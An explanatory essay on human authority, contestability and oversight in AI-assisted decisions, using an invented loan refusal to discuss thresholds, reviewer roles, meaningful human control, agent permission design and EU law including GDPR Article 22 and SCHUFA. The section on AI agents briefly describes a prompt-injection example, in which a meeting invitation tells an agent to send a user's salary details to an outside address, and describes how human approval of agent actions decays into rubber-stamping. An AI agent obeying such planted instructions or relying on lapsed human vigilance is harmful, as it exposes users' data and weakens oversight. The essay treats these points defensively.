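# Human authority, contestability and interpretability in AI-supported decisions

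## AI-assisted decisions and the people involved

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a particular person for which an AI system supplies a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to flag possible disease on scans, employers to sort job candidates, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for benefits. A member of staff often signs the result.

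Regulators and critics commonly make three demands of this arrangement. The person who signs should have human authority, meaning a recognised and usable power to decide the case, including the power to reject the AI's advice. Somebody should be able to give an explanation of how or why the decision came about. The decision should also be contestable, meaning that the people it affects have a practical way to challenge it and to have it changed if the challenge is sound. These demands are distinct, as looking at a single case quickly shows, but people tend to confuse them because each seems to amount to keeping a human involved.

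### An invented loan case

In a hypothetical case, someone applies to a bank for a consumer loan. The bank's AI model estimates the probability of repayment at 0.46. This is below the bank's threshold of 0.50, so the system recommends refusal, and a loan officer decides. Nobody at the bank knows that the file records the applicant's monthly income as €2,100 when it is actually €2,600. With the correct income, the estimate would be 0.55, which is above the threshold.

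The bank first assembles a file from the application form and the applicant's credit history, and people choose which facts the model may use. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds demonstration scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 credit records, leaving out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. It keeps monthly income, and a higher income indicates a lower risk of default. The invented model treats income the same way, so a missing €500 lowers its estimate. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, according to the European Parliament's summary. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

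The model then gives the file a score, and the threshold determines the recommendation. A bank using the same model but a threshold of 0.45 would have recommended approval.

The loan officer then sees either the score and the factors behind it or only the word "refuse". TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that a recommendation carries with it a series of earlier analytical steps and can steer the person who formally makes the choice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence should have led elsewhere, makes this worse. The officer follows the recommendation or overrides it, and the bank notifies the applicant of the outcome. If the bank offers a review or appeal, the applicant may then request one.

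### Who can see what, and who can change it

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank, though a bank that built its own model would be both. A reviewer considers the AI's output before or after the decision takes effect, so the loan officer is a reviewer, and so is anyone who later hears an appeal. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank makes the decision about.

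A plausible division of knowledge and power in the loan case looks like this:

| Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (software company) | The model's design, training data and test results, but not this applicant's file | The model, and the screen on which the officer reads its output |
| Deployer (bank) | All the files, the threshold, overall approval and default rates | The threshold, the officer's powers, the wording of the notice, the appeal route |
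| Reviewer (loan officer) | This file, the recommendation, perhaps the score | The outcome of this case, if the bank allows it |
| Decision subject (applicant) | Their own circumstances, and whatever the notice contains | Nothing directly, but they can send evidence or ask for a review |

Neither the applicant nor the officer can spot the income error alone, because the applicant does not know what the file contains and the officer does not know the applicant's true income. Improving the model would not give either of them the missing information.

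### False approvals, false refusals and the threshold

A false approval is a loan to someone who then fails to repay, and it costs the bank money on the default. A false refusal turns away someone who would have repaid, so the bank loses the earnings it would have made. Technical papers usually write "false positive" and "false negative", but which error each term refers to depends on which outcome the author counts as positive. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) counts default as the positive outcome, so a good borrower turned away is a false positive.

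A threshold follows from how bad each error is. Let p be the probability of repayment, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false refusal. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because that is the chance of default times the damage. Refusing has an expected cost of p × R. Approval is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when

p ≥ A / (A + R).

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace this result to medical research of the 1970s and list lending among its uses. If β is the loss from a false refusal divided by the loss from a false approval, the threshold is 1/(1 + β). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to the choice of whether to keep a donated kidney in its regular allocation sequence, using values of β from 0.1 to 9. Over that range, the threshold falls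 from about 0.91 to 0.10 even though the predictions stay the same.

By setting its threshold at 0.50, the bank in effect treats a false refusal and a false approval as equally bad. If it counted a false refusal as 1.2 times as bad as a false approval, the threshold would fall to about 0.455, and the applicant would pass at 0.46 even with the wrong income on file. If it counted a false approval as 1.25 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold would rise to about 0.556, and the applicant would fail even with the right income. Dominitz and Manski regard the use of one half as a convention that is well motivated only if the two losses are identical and the prediction model is correctly specified.

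A cutoff of 0.50 would be a strange choice for a real lender. A bank that stands to lose €5,000 on a default and earn €500 on a repaid loan would, on those figures alone, want a repayment probability of at least about 0.91. The invented case uses 0.50 to keep the arithmetic easy.

But the hard part is deciding whose losses go into A and R. To the bank, a false refusal means lost interest. To the applicant, it may mean no car, and without the car no job. Repayment data can't settle how much the applicant's loss should count. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls decision thresholds value-laden for this reason: they reflect how the decision-maker weighs one error against the other. Better prediction doesn't remove the problem. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) makes the point for calibrated scores, which match real frequencies: even when about 46 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.46 do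 repay, someone still has to choose the cutoff. A bank may coherently reply that it is a business and will count only its own losses, but that is also a value judgement.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are, because a lender can count its bad loans but not the applicants it wrongly refused. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 2012 records from the US lending platform LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans, 8,644 ended in default, but nobody observed how the rejected applicants would have done. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes the same gap at a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and had 169 defaults. Statisticians use methods known as reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but the paper concludes that the bank's data are not enough to determine the quantity that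 such a correction needs.

The income error is a slightly different kind of mistake. Dominitz and Manski note that an inaccurate estimate leads to a wrong decision only if it lands on the other side of the threshold from the true probability. If the missing €500 had lowered an estimate from 0.85 to 0.76, the decision would have been the same, but here it moved the estimate across the threshold. The corrected estimate of 0.55 shows that the bank, by its own rule, should have recommended approval. It does not show that the applicant would have repaid, since it leaves a 45% chance of default. An appeal can uncover this kind of mistake, but nobody will find out whether the refusal was also a false refusal unless the bank makes the loan.

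### Assisting, deciding or directing

The same screen, showing 0.46 and a recommendation to refuse, can put a loan officer in very different positions. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who used AI systems in their jobs, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. From the interviews, they identified three roles an AI system can have, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

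A system used as an assistant supports a worker who makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The doctors in the study worked this way. They wanted to know when an output might be unreliable and which alternatives the system had evaluated, so they could check the output against their own reasoning.

When the system acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and staff explain it. All five finance workers dealt with automated underwriting of this kind. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and could offer them only an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters, circumstances the system gave them little way to record. Lee and colleagues call this problem accountability-authority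 asymmetry, meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide those outcomes has moved to the AI.

The manager role covers systems that direct work, such as shift schedulers, and some that only make recommendations. Lee and colleagues assigned a recommending system to this role when the organisation expected staff to follow its output and required them to justify departures. For example, a recruiting director said that colleagues who disagreed with the system had to explain themselves to the team.

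This last test is the useful one for the loan case because it may show that a bank's description of its own system is wrong. Even if the bank calls the model an assistant, the model is working as a manager if an officer must write a memo to head office to approve at 0.46 but can refuse without writing anything. It is an arbiter if the officer cannot approve at all.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common each role is. Role and industry also overlap almost completely in the sample, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the apparent effect of an arbiter may come from working in a bank. They interviewed no customers. The distinction itself needs less evidence, since anyone can check who issues the decision in a given workflow and who has to answer for it.

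### Deciding every case, monitoring, or entering on appeal

Workflows also differ in when the person comes in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who works as a "gate" from one who works as a "switch" by what happens if the person does nothing. An officer is a gate if no decision is made until they click to send the refusal letter. If letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, the officer is a switch, and doing nothing means a refusal. The officer might read the same files with the same care in both cases.

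An officer whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, even if they click through 200 recommendations in a morning, so the role alone guarantees very little protection. The law requires more. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They reserve the term human oversight for the monitoring role, in which a person watches the system, judges its outputs and intervenes where needed. One officer can hold both roles, but it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process that one is also running.

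People who approve each decision are commonly called "in the loop", and those who monitor and step in on exceptions are "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. The committee that chose 0.50 is over the loop. It has arguably settled more of this applicant's case than the officer has, although it will never read the file.

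A person may also become involved only on appeal. Under Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the consumer credit directive, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment uses automated processing of personal data can request and obtain human intervention from the lender. If a bank relied on this alone, no person would review most refusals, and the safeguard would depend on applicants knowing about it and asking for it.

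The appeal reviewer fits awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme. Their after-the-fact monitor, who might audit the logs every week, changes the system's future behavior but not its past decisions, whereas an appeal reviewer reopens one past decision. The tidiest solution is probably to treat the appeal as a second decision process with the reviewer as its gate, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The appeal reviewer also has the applicant's side of the story, which the loan officer lacked.

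### One refusal, three problems

Suppose the bank gives its loan officer full authority. The officer reads the file carefully, feels free to approve the loan, and refuses it because €2,100 a month looks too low. The refusal letter contains no reasons, and the bank doesn't accept appeals. A person really has decided this case, but the error in the income figure goes uncorrected because nothing in the file gave the officer reason to doubt it.

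A second bank explains its loan refusals clearly. Its letter to one applicant gives a recorded income of €2,100 as the main factor, and the applicant sees at once that the figure is wrong. But branch staff cannot change the system's decision, and nobody at the bank is responsible for reopening cases, so the applicant knows why the bank refused the loan but cannot get the decision corrected.

A third bank has a good appeals process. Its refusal letters give no reasons, but anyone it refuses may send in new documents. A clerk enters the new information and reruns the model, and the bank acts on the result. Our applicant guesses that payslips might help and sends them, the estimate rises to 0.55, and the bank grants the loan. The challenge succeeded even though the bank gave no explanation and nobody exercised any judgement, since the clerk only typed in a number. An applicant who guessed wrong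 and sent proof of address would still have been refused.

In a variation of this case, the income really is €2,100, but the file doesn't show that an old missed payment followed a long stay in hospital. The model has no field for that, so rerunning it gives 0.46 again, and payslips won't help. With a clear letter, the applicant would at least know that the missed payment counted against them. To get any further, they need a reviewer who can listen to their explanation and has the power to approve the loan at 0.46.

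## What it takes for a person to hold authority

A bank's rulebook can allow loan officers to approve a loan that scores 0.46, below the approval threshold, even if no one at the branch is able to use that power. The rulebook gives officers formal authority because it leaves the decision to them and permits approvals below the threshold. An officer has effective authority if, in practice, they can decide the case either way and do decide it themselves instead of passing on the recommendation.

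Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but conditions in the job centres made that authority hard to use. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

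Human authority has to be recognised as well as usable. A person may be able to determine an outcome without having the right to. At a bank that forbids overrides, for example, an officer might discover that typing in a higher income gets an application approved. The officer would have to hide this, so nobody could ask for their reasons, and an applicant at another branch would get no such help.

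### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. The paper is about oversight that reduces risk, but the conditions also apply well to anyone who has to decide a case.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. An attentive, well-informed loan officer lacks it if the "approve" button only forwards a request that nobody at head office opens. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and distinguish it from a real but unattractive option.

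A person has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation": what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they can do about it and what would happen if they did. An officer who sees only the word "refuse" can press either button but doesn't know which one to press. It is harder to say whether the officer in the original case has epistemic access, because they see a file but it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objectives. By that standard, the officer seems to know enough if they are aware that income records are sometimes wrong and can ask for a payslip, but too little if the bank's procedure rules out asking.

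Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, an officer at the end of a double shift may have full power to override the system and know what a suspicious file looks like, yet still fail to notice one.

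The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to do what the role is for, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. An officer who refuses everyone because approvals involve more paperwork may fully meet the other three conditions. TechDispatch puts Australia's Robodebt scheme under this heading. From 2016 to 2019 the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, because internal targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy. Describing this as a problem with the staff's intentions is a little unfair, since management had set the targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, argues that designers may be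 unable to stop someone with ill intentions from overseeing badly, but could make the right intentions more likely by making the work satisfying and motivating.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This helps separate having authority from using it well. An officer who turns applicants down out of prejudice has authority and abuses it, and we blame them because the decision was theirs. So the first three conditions bear on whether a person holds authority, while fitting intentions bear on whether that authority does the applicant any good.

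The officer with the dead button is in the opposite position: their name is on the letter, but they have no responsibility for its contents. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. (The literature on "moral crumple zones", covered later, is about who then takes the blame.) People seem to notice when they are in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These findings describe how participants felt, not what they knew, but they suggest that a designer can't treat the four conditions as independent.

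All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues keep words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different levels of knowledge and power. They leave open how much is enough, so a bank can't determine this from the definition alone.

### Control over the whole system

A second account, "meaningful human control", starts from the system instead of the person using it. The term comes from the political and legal debate on autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that people now use it in many other contexts for the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, where no moral agent is responsible.

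The principle of meaningful human control won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two conditions necessary for a system to be under meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

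A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts or the reasons had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies based on snow in the background. It gave good results on its pictures, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

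The loan model responds to recorded income, which usually matches real income closely enough but does not in our applicant's case. One bad record does not make the system fail the tracking condition, which requires only reasonable reliability. The missed payment that followed a hospital stay is a more serious problem, because the model cannot take the hospital stay into account. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so the bank can still meet the condition if it has an officer who hears about the hospital stay and can act on it.

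Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a gap, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could easily arise at a lender if the software company's engineers know that the model ignores hospital stays and assume that loan officers account for them, while the officers assume that the model already does.

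Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, against some critics of autonomous weapons, that an operator need not make a decision close in time to every attack. They say people can exercise control from a distance, for instance when planning an operation, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough for this to work.

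The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator, so a lending system could be under the meaningful control of the bank's credit committee while the loan officer has no authority at all. The committee's goals could also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

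The two accounts answer different questions. An applicant who hears that "a person decided" wants to know about the officer, but people above the officer may be enough to satisfy tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of a duty to check beforehand connects the two levels. People who will later depend on a system must check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, as pilots should before they are locked into an automated cockpit. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A loan officer could reasonably ask, before handling any files, what pressing "approve" does.

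### Does authority have to improve the outcome?

TechDispatch defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It adds that the person must have the power and the position to monitor the system substantively. It defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible positive impact on outcomes, such as less harm, more fairness or greater reliability. Sterz and colleagues use the two words as synonyms and define them by the person's situation. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

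Read literally, both TechDispatch definitions require oversight to improve outcomes. Suppose an officer reads 1,000 files carefully and overrides the model in 40 of them, correctly in 20 and wrongly in the other 20. If all the errors are equally serious, the bank would have done just as well without the officer, so by these definitions the oversight was neither meaningful nor effective. Yet the officer still held authority, as a mediocre judge does, because the officer decided all 1,000 cases. If that authority never improves outcomes, one of the main reasons for wanting it is gone. Whether other reasons remain, such as an applicant's claim to a human hearing, is a separate question.

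It is harder to tell whether an officer who never overrides the system has authority. They may have considered 1,000 recommendations and agreed with every one, or they may have approved all 1,000 without looking. The decisions are identical, so no measure of outcomes can distinguish the two. The counterfactual test behind tracking can, because it depends on whether the officer would have departed from the recommendation if the file had contained a good reason to. A bank can find out by planting some files with serious errors. An officer who catches the errors has authority, even if they have never needed to override a recommendation on a real file.

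Results are also a skewed measure in lending because they include defaults from an officer's bad approvals but no record of wrongful refusals. A bank that judged its officers' authority by visible results would encourage them to refuse loans.

Even if a bank's manuals suggest that it meets all four conditions, a regulator is right to ask whether fewer people come to harm. But that question is about whether the officer's authority is worth having, and the bank should first establish that the officer has authority.

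### Penalties, time limits, flags and menus

The definitions are harder to apply when a person has only partial authority. One case is an officer who may override the model but must file a report each time. On Sterz and colleagues' distinction, this override is unattractive but real, so the officer keeps causal power. The requirement damages authority by affecting the officer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report each override, and expect to have no good explanation for it, may let outputs stand that they would otherwise have changed. TechDispatch describes a similar fear that the system will turn out to have been right.

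Having to explain oneself can also make people more attentive, so the problem is less accountability itself than the extra work attached to only one of the two answers. If approving at 0.46 takes a half-hour memo and refusing takes a click, the officer will approve only those applicants who seem worth half an hour, and the bank has in effect raised its standard for approval without changing the model. Requiring a short reason for both answers would remove this bias. In the extreme case, where an override would get the officer fired, it is hardly honest to call it an available option. Fischer and Ravizza's theory likewise treats coercive threats as an excuse because a threatened person no longer acts on the merits.

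An officer with twenty seconds per file gets through 180 files an hour. A fast decision can still carry authority if the time is enough for the question. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker presses the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone, because the worker knows all they need to know. Other questions take longer. TechDispatch gives the example that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. In twenty seconds, an officer can notice that an income field is blank but has nowhere near enough time to compare €2,100 with three months of payslips. At this pace, the officer has authority over blank fields but very little over our applicant's case.

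An officer who sees only the files that the AI flags has authority over those cases alone. Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the things that can help, since a person with fewer files can know more about each. But TechDispatch warns against assuming that a system will hand over its atypical cases, because it may not detect that they are atypical or may have no mechanism for passing them on. Our applicant's file looks ordinary, with a modest income and a score a little below the threshold. If the system flags only missing data and contradictory entries, the refusal goes out and the officer never knows that the file existed. Whoever wrote the flagging rule has authority over the unflagged cases. The officer would regain some of that authority by having the right to open any file and by receiving a random sample of unflagged ones.

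The last case is an officer who chooses freely from options that the AI selected. Here, giving the person less authority may lead to better outcomes. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the machine's answer stands. If it has several, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, people restricted in this way made more accurate decisions together with the system. Under a results-based definition, the narrower choice would therefore count as more effective oversight.

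The four conditions don't obviously catch the problem either. Self-control is the ability to take any path in one's decision situation, but here the AI has determined which paths are available. Suppose the screen offers "refuse" and "approve a smaller loan at a higher rate". The officer may deliberate carefully between them, but the right response to our applicant's file is to ask for a payslip, which isn't on the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Jim chooses, but on the reading they cite, responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. A menu of loan offers is far less sinister but raises the same question of who wrote it, though the menu is only advice if the officer can add an option.

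### Reserving some decisions for people

All these cases depend on a person staying alert and willing while the system runs. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to reduce this dependence by fixing in advance which steps are reserved for people.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, build on the finding that people monitor automation less actively as it becomes more reliable. They argue that better training or interfaces can't fix this, so a design should not rely on monitoring alone. They propose "Non-Delegable Junctures", steps whose quality standards are human-authored, so that a step handed to an AI would no longer meet them. Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. They reserve three steps for people: assembling the relevant concepts of the field, deciding on the categories,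 and testing the finished categories in discussion with others. An AI may propose categories, but the software blocks it from applying them to the texts until someone has recorded a human validation.

The claim is about the nature of these steps, so a more capable AI would not affect it. It is most convincing for the discussion with other people, because the purpose of that step is to find out whether they agree. It is less convincing where success can be measured independently. Predicting repayment doesn't require a human to set the standard, since borrowers either repay or don't. But the choice of threshold has no such measure, so it is a better candidate than the score for a step reserved for humans.

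Lehle and Kaesmayr present the idea as one way to implement the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, though not as compliance in itself. They have not tested it on practitioners. A more basic worry is that the checkpoint can establish that a person signed, but not that they thought about what they were signing. The design guarantees formal authority at the right moments, but effective authority still depends on the person's time, knowledge and attention, though having only a few such moments helps.

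Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides engineering work into small units and sets the role of AI separately for each. In some units, the AI's output is accepted if it passes a fixed set of automatic checks. In others, an authorised engineer makes the judgement, with or without AI advice, and some units exclude AI altogether. Tan tried this on a 17-unit analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written design program passed all 23 of its automatic checks and was accepted without further human approval. The stress results looked favourable, but the supporting evidence did not meet the standard Tan had set before the run, so an engineer had to judge them. This was a single demonstration run by the framework's author, who claims no gain in safety or productivity from it.

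Tan also writes that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness", a limit that applies to every arrangement in this section. The loan officer's signature makes the refusal the bank's decision, but the applicant's income is still €2,600. This is a reason not to put a human signature on everything. If a computer can compare the income on file with a payslip, it will catch the error in the applicant's income more reliably than a tired person with formal authority, and the officer can spend the time considering the hospital stay.

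### Approving what an AI agent does

So far the officer has faced one recommendation at a time. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, using other software along the way. In lending, an agent might pull the applicant's records, order a credit search, ask for payslips, rescore the file and send the letter. The officer could approve every action, approve a plan at the start, or set limits and let the agent work within them.

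Approving every action often doesn't give a person the most authority they could have. The best evidence for this comes from programming. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the actions are probably harmless. So Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that asks less often. But low stakes alone don't easily explain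 a fall from 17% to 5% within the same study.

Users have reasons besides laziness to approve commands mechanically. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes twenty seconds to read properly, a user spends more than five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command. Most people will start to skim well before that, and each harmless prompt gives them another reason to. Sterz and colleagues note that it can be rational to pay attention to other things when a system performs reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Experiments on reviewers of single recommendations, covered later, find related effects. Many users give up on the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

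Users respond differently to plans than to single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The comparison is imperfect because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but a plan also shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command does not. An officer who reads "rescore the file, then refuse if it is below 0.50" can reply "ask for payslips first". The same officer would probably approve a request to run the scoring tool without question.

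The weakness of a plan is that the agent will meet things nobody foresaw and choose its detailed steps as it goes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the term "intent gap" for the problem that a record can prove someone authorised a task without proving they intended a particular effect of it. The review also argues that consent at the start isn't enough for oversight. The person must be able to withdraw permission midway, and the system must be able to stop the next action when they do.

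Limits set in advance deal with some of this without requiring anyone to be vigilant. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an easily overlooked instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent has permission only to read the calendar, so the system blocks both the salary lookup and the email, even if nobody recognises the instruction as an attack. Limits are poor at controlling what an agent can learn by combining records. An agent may have permission to read each of five records about an applicant although nobody agreed to the profile it can build from all five, and Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that ties such cumulative use to the original task.

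Limits also move authority to an earlier moment and often to a different person. Whoever sets them has to understand what the agent can do, as the tracing condition requires. Claude Code's auto mode goes further by having an automated classifier judge each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, far more than the testers did. On these figures, it protects users better than they protect themselves, but it doesn't give them more say over any single command. Their authority lies in choosing the mode, writing the rules and interrupting. Some users seem to exercise it that way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often.

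A person can interrupt an agent's action only before it is complete. Surapani and colleagues describe an unresolved dilemma about how often to prompt for approval. Too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, but with too few, a prompt may come after an irreversible step. Their provisional answer is to sort actions by consequence. An agent can read low-risk data under narrow permissions with a log, while payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the person whose authority it is using. The approval prompt should show the proposed action, the data involved and what led to the request, because "allow this action?" alone doesn't show the person what they are agreeing to.

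If the lending agent prompts the officer only before sending a refusal letter, it may already have ordered a credit search that other lenders can see. The officer can still withhold the letter, but it is too late to prevent the search. A second prompt before the search would add one click per file, and it would stay useful only if the bank did not add many more prompts.

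## When the law counts a decision as human

When a loan officer accepts 200 AI recommendations in a morning, EU data protection law may treat all 200 decisions as made by a machine, even though the officer signed them. This matters to applicants because some of their rights depend on whether there was meaningful involvement, which in law means that a person took a real part in the decision and did not merely approve it.

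### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A stricter rule covers sensitive data such as health records. Suppose the bank added hospital stays to its model to make allowance for our applicant's missed payment. It could then take solely automated decisions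 with that data only if applicants explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allowed it.

If a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, the bank needs no exception and owes no Article 22 safeguards, however much weight the officer gives the score. An applicant can therefore have a right to human review at a fully automated bank but not at one with a hurried loan officer. The consumer credit directive's right to human intervention closes much of this gap for consumer loans, because it doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. Article 22 gives no similar right to a rejected job applicant whose file a recruiter briefly read.

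Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply approve automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. The guidelines set no minimum review time per file and no minimum rate of overrides, so regulators and judges decide the borderline cases.

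### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, estimates for lenders how likely a person is to meet payment obligations. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

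The Court found three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To establish a significant effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

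The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because Article 22 would then not cover the agency's scoring. The agency would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. It left the German court to decide whether national law on credit scoring provided a valid exception.

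This reasoning blurs the distinction lawyers usually draw between profiling and decision-making. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes it as strictly the stage before decision-making. After SCHUFA, profiling can itself count as the decision if it settles what is decided later. This makes an agency's legal position depend, awkwardly, on how its customers use its scores. A score may count as a decision if a bank refuses nearly everyone below a cutoff, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among many.

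Suppose the bank in the loan case buys its estimate of 0.46 from a credit agency, and its officers approve eight of every 1,000 applicants who score below 0.50. This is close to the facts of SCHUFA, so the agency needs one of the exceptions, even if the officers read every file, because their work comes after the agency's decision. If they approved 150 of the 1,000, the bank would draw less strongly on the score, but the Court gave no percentage at which the agency would stop needing an exception.

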